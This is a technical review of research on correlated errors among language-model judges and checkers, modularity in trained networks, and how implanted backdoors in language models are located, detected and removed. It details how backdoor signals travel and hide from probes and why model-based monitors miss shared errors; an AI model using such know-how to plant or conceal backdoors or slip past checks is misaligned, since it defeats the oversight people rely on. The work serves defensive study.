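*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. When one model checks another, a more accurate checker makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match the mistakes of the model it checks.

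When models make correlated errors, a panel of them provides far fewer independent votes than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models that acted as judges. A standard formula estimates the number of independent votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. For this panel, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

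Pairwise correlations can still understate how often a whole group fails together. For example, three models might face four equally common kinds of question. On each of the first three kinds, a different model is the only one to fail, and on the fourth, all three fail. Each model is then wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, just as if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, twice the rate independence would give.

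Something similar may happen with real models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. No vote among their answers could get those problems right. But the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure.

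An obvious remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept shares p and q of the false claims, and their errors have correlation r, they both accept a share equal to

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

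The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. When they read the judgements another way, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

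Diversity helped so little partly because the models made so many mistakes that even independent errors would often have overlapped. Correlation matters more when errors are rare. If two checkers each accept 1% of false claims, the formula gives the share that both accept as 0.01% if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.26, that share rises to about 0.27%, and almost all of it comes from what the checkers have in common.

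### Does a learned network meet the four conditions?

On an aircraft computer, engineers write the rules for each boundary, and the hardware applies them to whatever software is running. A program can't edit the memory management unit's table to change those rules. In a neural network, training shapes both the parts and the interfaces between them. If an attention head's output would reduce errors, training can strengthen it and adjust later layers to use it. Poisoned training data can therefore create both a backdoor and the channel that carries its signal.

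In most language models, fixed code that training cannot change prevents a token from receiving information from later tokens. But this rule only restricts flow between positions in the text, so a backdoor trigger can still affect the tokens that follow it. Freezing the base model while training an adapter also gives limited protection, because the adapter's output can still change what the model does.

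The residual stream is shared, and nothing prevents a layer from overwriting what an earlier layer wrote, much as the keyboard data on Phobos I overwrote the flight control memory. Most transformers also rescale the whole vector to a standard size before each layer reads it. If one component writes a signal 100 times as large as everything else, the rescaling shrinks the other signals to about 1% of the total. Processor time is less of a problem, since a plain transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token and a faulty head cannot slow the others down. Mixtures of experts are more exposed, because tokens may have to compete for room in the same expert.

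The parts of a network don't have independent causes of failure either. They all learn from the same data in the same training run, so one set of poisoned examples can affect any of them. Two adapters from unrelated authors still share the faults of their base model. Separate models help somewhat, but Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

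Checking signals inside a network is difficult because nobody has specified what a correct signal looks like. In the systems Harper and colleagues describe, the outputs of all healthy channels must match bit for bit, so any difference reveals a fault. Two networks trained separately on the same task usually represent the same information with different numbers, so the same comparison would flag them even when both were healthy.

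Final outputs are easier to check, especially when they can be compared with something reliable, such as the refund shop's order records. For more open-ended answers, the checker is often another model. Gorbett and colleagues tried to detect errors that two models shared. One of their checks was to ask a model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If the model answers "true" to both, one answer must be wrong. But if it gets both claims wrong, its answers are still consistent, so this check misses the error.

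They also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those both models had accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would give 50%. That might be good enough to decide which answers a person should look at first, but it is far too weak for a boundary that has to stop an attacker.

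A designer can instead enforce the boundary outside the model with ordinary code, which poisoned training data cannot change. This code controls what information reaches the model and what the model's outputs can do.

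## Are trained neural networks modular, and does more modularity make them sturdier?

Code outside a model can block some harmful outputs, but it can't stop a fault in one part of the model from disrupting the rest. Whether a fault spreads depends on how the network learned to divide up its work during training.

In a transformer, every component writes to the same residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron in a feed-forward layer multiplies its own fixed vector by its activation, a number that measures how strongly it is firing, and adds the result to the stream. Every later layer can read only the total. If one neuron adds 3 to a coordinate of the stream and another adds 5, the next layer gets 8, with no record of where it came from.

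If a transformer has modules at all, they are therefore groups of neurons, or groups of directions in the stream, that happen not to interfere with each other much. The architecture has no built-in boundaries between them in the stream.

### Three levels of modularity

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) distinguishes three ways a network can keep two functions apart.

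The strictest is unit-level modularity, in which the two functions use different neurons.

In orthogonal modularity, the functions share neurons but use directions at right angles to each other. Suppose a network represents two quantities, x and y, with two neurons. One neuron's activation is x + y and the other's is x − y, so each neuron depends on both quantities. Half the sum of the activations is x and half their difference is y, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each quantity its own axis.

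In linear modularity, the directions don't have to be at right angles. Suppose each unit of x adds (1, 0) to the two activations and each unit of y adds (0.6, 0.8). With x = 2 and y = 5, the activations are (5, 4). Setting the first neuron to zero to erase x would give (0, 4), which also removes part of y's contribution. Solving for x and y, setting x to zero and converting back gives (3, 4), which is what y contributed.

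A network that is modular at a stricter level is also modular at the looser ones. Saha and colleagues test whether a network is modular at a given level using double dissociation, a test from neurology. For example, one patient with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but still recognises objects, while a patient with damage elsewhere has the opposite problem. The two cases suggest that the brain handles faces and objects separately. The first patient alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because recognising faces might be harder than recognising objects and fail first.

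In a network, the researchers use ablation instead of brain damage. They switch off the part assigned to task 1, measure the accuracy lost on both tasks, and then do the same with the part assigned to task 2. The score is

max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the losses on the intended tasks and c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the other task. Suppose switching off the first part costs 60 points on task 1 and 10 on task 2, and switching off the second costs 50 points on task 2 and 15 on task 1. The score is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. A perfect separation would score close to 1.

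### Separate functions in shared neurons

Saha and colleagues ran this test on recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry their internal state from one step to the next. Each network had 256 neurons and learned 11 simple tasks like those psychologists give to people and animals. The researchers compared softplus neurons, whose output can keep growing as their input grows, with tanh neurons, whose output levels off at 1 or −1.

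They first chose two unrelated tasks. In one, the network has to point away from a stimulus, and in the other, report which of two stimuli is stronger.

| How the parts were defined | Score with softplus neurons | Score with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any linear directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The two tasks used largely separate directions in the tanh network, but someone who examined it one neuron at a time would conclude that it had no modules. A more thorough search for the best way to group its neurons raised the score only to 0.08.

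A flexible enough search might find apparent modules in anything, so the researchers ran controls on ten networks trained on a different task, judging either motion or colour. The directions they found scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random directions with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for directions fitted to shuffled answers. The modules were therefore a property of the networks rather than an artefact of the search.

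The separation also disappeared when the tasks overlapped. Saha and colleagues paired the task of reporting the stronger stimulus with a version that added a delay, and then with one that required the network to ignore some of the stimuli. Even at the best setting, the tanh network scored 0.000 and 0.002 on these pairs, and the softplus network scored about 0.05 on both. A fault in how the network compares stimuli would harm every task that relies on the comparison. Such overlap is probably common in language models, where almost every task needs grammar and word meanings.

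The evidence for larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues looked in image models for separate directions for content (what a picture shows) and style (how it is painted), then found each test image's nearest neighbours along each set of directions. In one model, Swin-Base, neighbours found along the style directions were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as those found along the content directions. When the researchers sorted whole neurons into two groups instead, the ratio was 1.1, where 1 means no separation. They found a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in small language models.

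These tests show that the information is separable, but not that the model uses it separately, because nobody tested the model with the directions removed. The difference was large in the motion and colour networks, where a single direction in the network's activity predicted the strength of the motion quite well. Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because the network relied on a larger set of directions.

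Modularity of the second or third kind can let anyone who knows a function's directions switch it off, but it gives less protection against a broken neuron. In the example with activations of x + y and x − y, an error of 1 in the first neuron makes both x and y wrong by 0.5. Separate neurons for x and y would have confined the error to one of them. Saha and colleagues make a similar point about brains, where local damage spares other functions only if neighbouring cells do the same job. They leave open how each level affects robustness.

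### Splitting a classifier into smaller networks

An engineer who wants to check or replace parts independently needs parts that work when taken out, and separate directions don't guarantee that. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained classifier can be split into smaller networks, one for each class, that together give the same answers as the original.

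Earlier researchers mostly judged such splits by their accuracy on test data. Lee and colleagues argue that this can miss changes near the decision boundary, the set of inputs where an arbitrarily small change can switch the classifier's answer. Most test inputs lie far from the boundary, so two classifiers can have nearly the same accuracy but different boundaries. This difference matters for attacks that use small perturbations, because they work by pushing an input across the boundary.

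They therefore compared the split and original classifiers on the 20% of inputs where the original was least decided, meaning that its top two classes had the closest scores. To pass, a split had to meet three conditions:

- The two versions disagree on at most 10% of these inputs, after an allowance for sampling error.
- No two parts share more than half of the neurons that they use between them.
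- Every part is at least 30% smaller than the original.

The researchers left the original weights alone and trained a mask for each class that switched off half the neurons. A small version of the language model BERT passed when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics. The split version disagreed with the original on 5% of the undecided inputs, and no two parts overlapped by more than 36%. The same model failed when it sorted news stories into four topics, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a DeiT, failed in every configuration.

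The news classifier shows how average accuracy can mislead. If the two versions disagreed only within the undecided fifth of the inputs, they would still agree on about 96% of all inputs. A tester who looked only at that figure would probably approve the split.

It is also easy to preserve a classifier's behaviour without dividing it. One standard pruning method, which removes individual weights, kept disagreement on the encyclopedia task to 1%. But the parts it produced overlapped by up to 99%, so all 14 were nearly the same network, and a fault in one would probably have been in all of them.

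Even in the successful split, the component for the worst of the 14 classes disagreed with the original on 51% of the undecided inputs. The split still passed as a whole because the final answer comes from comparing all 14 scores, which can make up for a mistake in one. Someone who reused that component alone wouldn't have this protection.

Lee and colleagues conclude that image models spread information about each class over many shared features, while BERT keeps more of it in separate places. However, they masked neurons, channels or individual weights, and didn't look for modules along rotated directions. Saha and colleagues found almost no separation between groups of neurons in Swin-Base, but plenty once they allowed other directions. The image classifiers may therefore have modules that no such mask can isolate. A better method might also find a split that this one missed.

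### Do single neurons have clear jobs?

Researchers have long suspected that language models are even less modular at the level of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for this. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had previously accepted the standard view. In the image model InceptionV1, one of the field's best-known examples, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the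 earlier confusion to flaws in the architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis.

Results for language models are similar. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

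For many tokens, a model also needs only a minority of its neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on a mixture of experts in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase within that limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows how far such findings apply to unpublished architectures, but expects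 at least some of them to carry over.

If these results hold up, faults should be easier to find, because a neuron with one clear job is easier to interpret than a neuron with many. But a neuron with one job can still serve several functions. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. If that neuron failed, the model might get worse at both topics. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts remain spread out even though the neurons involved are readable.

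The experiments that set neurons to zero show that a model can do without its least active neurons on a given token. They don't show that faults stay isolated either, because they silence neurons that were nearly silent anyway. If a flipped bit or a backdoor makes a neuron fire strongly on the wrong token, that neuron writes its vector into the shared stream, where every later layer can read it.

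### Noise that makes networks modular

Neural networks aren't usually trained to be modular. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) studied how to encourage modularity, using a task with an obvious modular solution. A small network received four numbers and had to produce four outputs, each of which depended on only one of the inputs. Ideally, the network would have four separate channels, but it can also solve the task by mixing all the inputs in its early layers and unmixing them later. Ordinary training tends to find one of these mixed solutions because there are far more of them.

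Qian and colleagues added random noise to the neurons during training. The result depended on the type of noise:

- Additive noise is equally large whatever a neuron is doing. Networks trained with it stayed mixed.
- Poisson noise has a variance that grows in proportion to the neuron's activity. It produced four separate channels.
- Multiplicative noise has a typical size that grows in proportion to the activity. It produced the clearest separation.
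- Dropout, a common technique that switches neurons off at random during training, also produced modules. Its noise grows with activity in the same way as multiplicative noise.

To see why, consider how much error the noise adds at the next layer. On average, the extra squared error is

σ² Σ W² |h|^α,

where σ sets the strength of the noise, h is a neuron's activity, W is the weight of one of its outgoing connections, and the sum runs over all the connections. The exponent α is 0 for additive noise, 1 for Poisson noise and 2 for multiplicative noise. With additive noise, activity drops out of the formula and only the squared weights matter. Their sum stays the same when a layer's signals are rotated into a mixture, so mixing costs nothing. With the other kinds, an active neuron with strong outgoing connections is expensive. Training reduces the cost by making neurons respond to fewer inputs,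 which lowers their overall activity.

The researchers then removed the noise and added the penalty itself to the training objective, a technique called regularisation. This regulariser sums W²h² over every connection in the network, and it produced modules without any noise. When they changed the task so that two of the inputs had to be combined, the network combined them in a single layer and kept the channels separate everywhere else, which an engineer would call a narrow interface.

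Tanh neurons gave less modular wiring than neurons whose output keeps growing with their input, which may help explain why Saha and colleagues' tanh network scored zero when they looked for separate neurons.

Stronger noise made the network more modular but less accurate. The amount of training data needed also grew exponentially with the number of separate inputs. If one input needs ten examples, four need roughly 10,000 and eight need roughly 100 million. The regulariser helps a network find modules when they are evident in the data, but finding them can still take a lot of data.

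Qian and colleagues tested whether the modular networks were sturdier by adding multiplicative noise after training. Given enough data, networks trained with their regulariser made smaller errors than networks trained with the usual penalty on squared weights, and this advantage appeared at about the same point as the modules did. The likely reason is that a mixed network's first output, unlike a modular network's, contains contributions from the other three inputs that are supposed to cancel out, and noise upsets the cancellation.

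The comparison is biased towards the new regulariser, though, because the researchers derived it from the damage that this kind of noise causes. Networks trained with it should resist such noise to some extent even without modules, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of modularity.

They also built some networks with separate channels and tested these on unfamiliar inputs rather than on noise. The networks learned a bell-shaped surface from two opposite quarters of a disc, then had to predict its height in the other two. The modular design was almost as accurate in the unseen quarters as in the familiar ones, while two non-modular designs did much worse. But in two or three of every 20 runs, the modular network learned a different surface that fitted the training data but was badly wrong elsewhere.

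### Modules for damaged images

Results also varied a lot between runs in an older experiment on image recognition. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise or a 90-degree rotation. They tested the networks on 160 unseen combinations of two to six corruptions.

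The researchers compared three methods, two of which used a single network for all the corruptions. One was ordinary training, and the other also trained the network to represent an image the same way whatever the corruption. In the third, modular method, they trained a network on clean images, froze it, and then trained a small module for each corruption to undo the damage inside the network. For an image with both blur and inverted colours, they inserted the modules for both corruptions.

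In the main results, the modular method had the highest average accuracy in almost every comparison, on handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces. The two single-network methods rarely did better than guessing on combinations of five or six corruptions. However, Mason and colleagues ran each experiment with three random starting points and presented the one they considered most instructive. With a different starting point, the modular method did better in some tests and substantially worse in others, particularly on faces.

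Most of this variation came from where in the network the researchers placed the modules. They put each module where it worked best on a single corruption. Several positions could work about equally well by that measure but perform very differently when modules had to work together, so testing each module alone would not have revealed the difference.

The method also requires someone to choose the modules based on which corruptions are present. That is reasonable for a camera system that can detect rain, but an attacker won't reveal the type of attack. A mixture of experts has a router that chooses experts automatically, but this gives an attacker another part to target.

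### Random noise and deliberate attacks

A network that withstands random noise may still fail against an attacker. Mason and colleagues state that their task isn't adversarial, and Qian and colleagues used only random noise.

Qian and colleagues' regulariser doesn't account for an attacker who pushes every connection in the same direction, as in the earlier example of 100 weak links. Suppose an output neuron receives its signal through either one connection of weight 1 or 100 connections of weight 0.1, and every sending neuron has an activity of 1. The squared weights add up to 1 in both designs, so the regulariser scores them equally, and independent random noise disturbs them equally. But an attacker who shifts every sending neuron's activity by 0.1 moves the output by 0.1 in the first design and by 1 in the second.

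Separate channels block one type of attack. If the first output depends only on the first input, an attacker who controls the other three inputs can't change it. Separate channels don't stop an attacker who controls the first input, because the first channel is supposed to respond to that input.

In ordinary image classifiers, vulnerability to adversarial attacks starts in the early layers and spreads to later ones. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided several networks into blocks of layers and retrained some blocks on attacked images while freezing the others. Retraining the early blocks made the networks much more robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. Conversely, on small images, retraining just the first two blocks of a robust network on ordinary images removed its robustness. On larger and more varied images, the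 middle blocks mattered as well.

The researchers also compared the signals inside a network for clean and attacked images. The signals already differed after the first block, and by the fourth they hardly overlapped. The later blocks received patterns that ordinary images never produce, so they could not reliably produce a correct answer. In dependability engineering terms, the early blocks passed on an external fault that the later ones could not detect.

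## Where in a network does an implanted backdoor sit?

Unlike an adversarial input, a backdoor leaves a trace inside the model that an inspector can look for. Researchers disagree about how much of the network it occupies. In 2026, one team almost eliminated a backdoor by switching off 0.42% of a language model's neurons. Another team traced a different backdoor to the attention heads that its model uses for ordinary French and German. The teams studied different kinds of backdoor with different tools, which may explain much of the disagreement.

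### Four ways to search a network

The simplest tool is ablation, which means switching off a component. Researchers have to choose what replaces the component's output, and many use its average, because later layers may never have received a zero.

A small programming mistake when ablating (switching off) attention heads can completely change which heads seem to matter. An attention layer collects the outputs of its heads and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of ablating a head in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads. The correct way sets the head's output to zero before the mixing. An easy mistake is to set the same positions to zero after the mixing, when they contain some of every head's output. The two methods had no heads in common among their five most important. Ablation also can't reveal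 damage to a skill the model never had. GPT-2 small scored 0% on an arithmetic test before any ablation, so ablation could not have lowered its score.

Activation patching moves a signal from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a text with the trigger and record what every component outputs.
2. Run it again with the trigger replaced by something harmless, so that the model behaves normally.
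3. Repeat the second run, but give one component the output it had in the first.

If the backdoor's behaviour comes back, that component carries some of its signal. Researchers often express the result as a percentage:

recovery = (patched − harmless) / (triggered − harmless) × 100.

Suppose a score for the model's tendency to use French is 5 with the trigger, −1 without it and 0.8 after patching one layer. Patching that layer has recovered 1.8 points of the 6-point gap, or 30%.

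These two tools usually test one component at a time, so they can miss a backdoor that either of two components can run alone. A learned mask tests many components at once. Researchers attach an on-off switch to every neuron, freeze the weights, and train the switches to find a combination that stops the backdoor but leaves ordinary answers intact.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a vector inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

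x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, called a feature, and each h measures how strongly that feature is present. For any given input, most h values are zero. Researchers can set an h to zero and rebuild the vector without that feature. They can also add a feature to a harmless input and see whether the backdoor behaviour appears, a method called steering. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the hope that such features will let people find a backdoor without knowing its trigger and then remove it.

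### From single neurons to whole layers

Early defences were based on the assumption that a backdoor sits in neurons that do little else. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the image model. In 2021, Wu and Wang pruned the neurons most sensitive to small adversarial changes in their weights. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, note that earlier pruning defences also reduced performance. They studied whole layers of small language models instead and found that the early feed-forward layers mattered most to the backdoor.

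Researchers fine-tuned the larger model, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, to produce toxic text after a trigger phrase. With the trigger, the average probability that its output was toxic, according to a separate classifier, was 0.29. Ablating the feed-forward part of layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 0.13 and 0.19, while ablating the attention part of the same layers lowered it only to about 0.25. Ablating the feed-forward parts of layers 2 and 3 together still left 0.12, about two fifths of the original effect. The backdoor therefore depended more on some parts of the network than on others, but no one or two layers contained all of it.

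Lamparth and Reuel also froze one feed-forward layer at a time while training on the poisoned data. Freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 weakened the backdoor about as much as freezing layer 2, to between 0.12 and 0.14. Yet ablating anything after layer 8 in the finished model made little difference. A backdoor's location evidently depends on which parts of the network can change during training, so finding it in one copy of a model doesn't establish where it would be in another.

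Many later defences also assume that the backdoor sits in a particular place. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews two that fall short when the assumption is wrong. One resets the weights of the upper layers, which leaves a backdoor in the lower layers intact. The other prunes attention heads that focus on a single word, which works less well when the trigger is a sentence.

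In tests on Llama 2, a trigger made many heads attend to the same words. The tests measured the similarity between pairs of heads, with 1 meaning identical patterns. For three different backdoors, the trigger raised the 99th percentile of these scores from 0.91 to 0.99, from 0.89 to 0.97 and from 0.93 to over 0.99. A trigger's effects can therefore be widespread even if their cause is small. High similarity is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which heads, if any, should be changed to repair the model.

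### The case for a separate circuit

The best evidence that a backdoor occupies a small part of a large model comes from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The study used LoRA adapters to add three kinds of backdoor to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. One made the model give a fixed refusal, another made it answer harmful requests and the third made it mislabel news stories. The triggers were a phrase, a short string of letters and a poetic writing style.

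For each backdoor, they trained two masks on only 100 examples. One mask had to keep the model's normal answers on all inputs, including those with the trigger. The other had to produce the attacker's output on triggered inputs using as few neurons as possible. Training these masks requires knowing the trigger in advance. The table gives the attack success rate before and after removing the neurons that the first mask switched off. It covers both the kind of data used to plant the backdoor and a different dataset.

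| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success, familiar data | Attack success, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed refusal | 0.42% | 100% to 0% | 100% to 0.4% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 0.13% | 90.6% to 5.5% | 96.1% to 5.5% |
| Llama, wrong labels | 0.14% | 100% to 15.2% | 100% to 30.1% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% to 1.2% | 99.6% to 5.5% |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 0.13% | 85.6% to 6.3% | 89.5% to 6.3% |
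| Qwen, wrong labels | 0.08% | 100% to 10.9% | 100% to 6.6% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the result in the first row, which is the best of the six. The poetic trigger still worked on 30% of new inputs in Llama. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers alone, so even 0.42% of them is about 1,900 neurons.

The removal did little damage to the model's performance on three general tests. In the first row, the model kept over 99% of that performance on average. Its score went from 72.5% to 72.0% on maths problems, from 68.8% to 67.2% on general knowledge, and from 56.6% to 57.0% on everyday situations. Performance dropped more on clean prompts like those used to plant the backdoor. A score for how closely the model's answers matched the reference answers fell from 80.2 to 72.1.

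Yu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor circuit is separate from ("orthogonal" to) the model's normal abilities, but their numbers don't support this well. The neurons that could run Llama's refusal backdoor on their own made up about 1.7% of the total, and the neurons shared by this circuit and the clean part of the model, which does its normal work, made up 1.70%. If both percentages are shares of the same total, almost the whole circuit lies inside the clean part. A random 1.7% of neurons would overlap with the clean part about as much, since the clean part contains 99.58% of all neurons.

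It also follows that the neurons whose removal stops the backdoor are mostly different from the neurons that can run it alone. This is possible because a mechanism can depend on many parts and fail when it loses a few of them, even if those few could not run it by themselves.

### The case for shared machinery

Gaperon is a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. A three-word, Latin-sounding phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

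Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether these triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. They used activation patching on 1,000 English passages. To find the trigger heads, they compared the real trigger with fake ones of the same length. To find the language heads, they left out the triggers and compared passages that began in French or German with passages that began in English. Then they took the ten most important heads from each search and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in either:

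J = s / (20 − s),

where s is the number of shared heads. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same.

Chance would produce far less overlap. The middle-sized model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, and the expected index would be below 0.01. This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to be chosen, but most of the trigger heads were in the upper third of the network. Even if both sets were drawn only from that third, they would share about 0.3 heads on average.

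The shared heads also produced similar outputs in both cases. For each model, Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the most overlap and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in every comparison but one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so these heads are probably a normal part of how the models choose a language.

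The trigger heads and language heads overlapped in both French and German, but switching off the shared heads affected the two languages differently. The model became much worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. For French, there was almost no effect in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. At least four of the ten trigger heads in each comparison were not among the top language heads, so some of the mechanism may be specific to the trigger.

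### Following the signal through the network

Kulumba and colleagues, from the same group, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. Some parts of the mechanism are much more concentrated than others.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for only 20% to 25%. The heads seem to assemble each word separately and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70%. Scrambling the tokens within the words destroyed the effect.

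The signal then travels through the middle of the network without any component adding much to it. In these layers, classifiers trained to tell French from English inside the model mostly label the text as English, so a defender who searched there for signs of French would miss the backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, but note that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden.

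Finally, the feed-forward part of the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The backdoor's whole signal passes through one token position. This is partly expected, because a transformer predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, and the trigger was at the end of the text, so the signal had to arrive there eventually. It is more informative that the signal arrives early and leaves no working backup at the other positions.

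The measured location also depended on how the researchers disabled the trigger for comparison. Restoring the signal at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they replaced the trigger with random noise, and 47% when they replaced it with common English words. Noise gave the lower figure because it disrupted the later heads that normally complete the signal. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

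### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break the same signal into features. They looked for features that were active after a trigger but not on ordinary text or on requests to translate into French or German. They gave each feature an F1 score, which is 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on no other prompts.

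Detectors were easy to find. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream all contained features with scores at or near 1. But most of these features had little control over what the model did. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, yet ablating the selected features at that site didn't reduce the switch to French at all, and steering with them produced French on only 1% of clean prompts.

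Features in the residual stream did control the language switch. Ablating a selected set reduced the share of triggered prompts that led to French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of these features to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, ablation reduced the switch from 92% to zero, but adding a feature almost never produced German. German makes up less than 1% of these models' training text, so adding one feature may not be enough to produce it.

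A feature can detect the trigger without controlling the backdoor's behavior if the rest of the network doesn't need that feature. Late in the network, a feature may instead reflect a decision made in earlier layers. At the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from triggered prompts. Ablating the selected features there didn't reduce the rate of switching to French, which was 77%, compared with 71% before.

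Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, to imitate an inspector who doesn't know the trigger. Some of the features could steer the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. However, passing the model's signals through those autoencoders mostly disabled the backdoor before the researchers removed any features, so they couldn't test whether removing them would stop it. They still needed triggered prompts to tell which features belonged to the backdoor.

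### What might reconcile the findings?

One difference is when the backdoor entered the model. Yu and colleagues added theirs to finished models with small adapters, while Gaperon learned its triggers along with French and German. A late, small change may become less entangled with the rest of the network, and Kulumba and colleagues warn that fine-tuned backdoors may work differently from the ones they studied. But GPT-2 Medium also got its backdoor through fine-tuning, and ablating two of its most important feed-forward layers left much of the backdoor's effect intact. None of these studies planted the same backdoor both ways and searched for it with the same tool.

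The implanted behaviour probably matters too. A model can memorise a fixed refusal, but it needs its general knowledge of French to continue an arbitrary text in French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing abilities in the same way. Even if they do, it may still be possible to remove them. The backdoor that made models answer harmful requests presumably relied on knowledge the models already had, yet removing 0.13% of neurons reduced its success rate from about 90% to about 6%.

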